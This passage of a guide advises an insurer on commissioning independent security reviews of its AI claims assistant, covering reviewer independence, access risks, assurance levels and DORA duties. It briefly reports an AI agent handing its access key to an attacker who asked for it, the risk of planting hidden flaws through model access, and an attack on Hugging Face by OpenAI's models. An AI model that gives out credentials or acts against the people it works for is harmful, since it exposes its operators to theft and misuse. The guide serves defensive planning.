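Some faults will come to light only months later, perhaps during another customer's test. SC Media recommends three contract terms to deal with this. The tester must keep a dated record of every run, including the environment's version, network rules, targets and model settings. It must tell the customer about any serious fault in an environment used for the customer's test, whoever discovers it. The customer may also ask which of its past runs the fault affected. Anthropic's missed transcripts show how difficult that question can be to answer without good records, even for a company with far more resources than the insurer.

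### Who pays and who sets the limits

The client normally chooses and pays the reviewer, who has a reason to write a favorable report in order to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of advanced AI developers to disclose financial relationships, and want standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and urge a search for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

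Refusing payment only partly secures a reviewer's independence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned repairs.

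METR discloses all this, along with its concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. That concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also extended the investigators' time on its premises from two days to six and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Readers can weigh the findings properly because they know these terms. For the incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

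The insurer can protect itself more cheaply. Someone other than the head of claims should choose the reviewers and receive the report at the same time as he does. The firm that designed the assistant shouldn't review it, and a firm that sells a prompt filter has an interest in recommending one. The contract can let the insurer correct factual errors in a draft but leave severity ratings to the reviewers. It can also require the final report to list anything removed at the insurer's request. Changing firms every few years also helps, since different testers find different flaws, but the new firm will spend its first days learning the system.

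### Reviewers as a way in

Reviewers need access that would also help an attacker. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the risks of such access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to threats such as model theft or misuse of a reviewer's login.

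Permission to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous, because someone could use it to plant a hidden flaw. Sending the model questions and seeing evaluation results were rated the least dangerous overall, but a person who can ask enough questions may be able to train a copy. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They point out that stolen credentials and access that outlasts the review make every other danger worse. These are ordinary security problems, and the insurer can address both with logins that expire on the last day of the test.

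Reviewers are also targets. METR (2026) describes two incidents at its own organisation. In one, in March 2026, an attacker found an application that a METR researcher had put online with a fault that silently switched off the login check. The attacker asked an AI agent running there for its access key and got it, then used the key over three weeks for model access worth about $600,000. METR's staff were slow to notice because their own evaluations also use models heavily, and the key had no spending limit.

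In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems while a fault in one system made some unpublished data from sensitive models reachable in principle. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any of this data. METR had a SOC 2 Type 1 report at the time, but such a report covers a single date, so it doesn't cover applications that staff put online later.

A client should therefore ask a reviewer some of the same security questions that the reviewer will ask the client. Hurel and colleagues recommend that clients assess a reviewer's security before granting access, and that contracts require the reviewer to report any breach and to destroy the data after the review. The insurer should give its testers their own key to the model, with a spending limit. It should also agree with them on where they will store the report, because an attacker could use its list of unrepaired flaws and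 its instructions for exploiting them.

Reviewers find fewer problems when they have less access, so withholding it is the wrong response to these risks. The insurer can instead have reviewers read the source code on the insurer's computers, replace real customer records with invented ones, and give the production settings to one named assessor for a week.

### Levels of assurance

An outsider who reads two favourable reports may not know that one reviewer checked the evidence and the other mostly believed what the client said. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies at the forefront of AI development to make that difference visible.

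At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would make still fewer assumptions and examine all relevant systems and processes, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make them feasible.

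A single penetration test or gap assessment doesn't earn any of these levels, because a level also depends on how much of the company the auditors examined and how much they had to trust it. The insurer doesn't need an AAL, but it can apply the same idea by having its reviewers state the evidence behind each conclusion. The board can then give less weight to a claim such as "the supplier deletes our prompts after 30 days" if the only evidence for it is a sales brochure.

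### Which reviews the law requires

Most rules on outside review of AI concern the developers of the largest models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers meet the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risks. Signatories commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues quote it, but the code doesn't define how much access is sufficient. These evaluators assess risks such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, not whether an insurer that rents the model has put a proper limit on refunds.

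California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. It does not require them to hire an outside reviewer.

For the insurer, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) matters much more. It covers banks, most insurers and other financial firms, whether or not they use AI. All but the very smallest have to test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA lists gap analyses, source code reviews and penetration tests among the suitable methods, and the testers can be employees if they are independent. Supervisors also select some firms for a threat-led penetration test on live systems, normally every three years. Those firms have to use outside testers for at least every third test, and the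 largest banks have to use them every time.

An assistant that pays claims may well support a critical or important function. The insurer should confirm with its compliance staff whether it does before ordering any review, because a test on a staging copy would not meet the requirement for a threat-led test.
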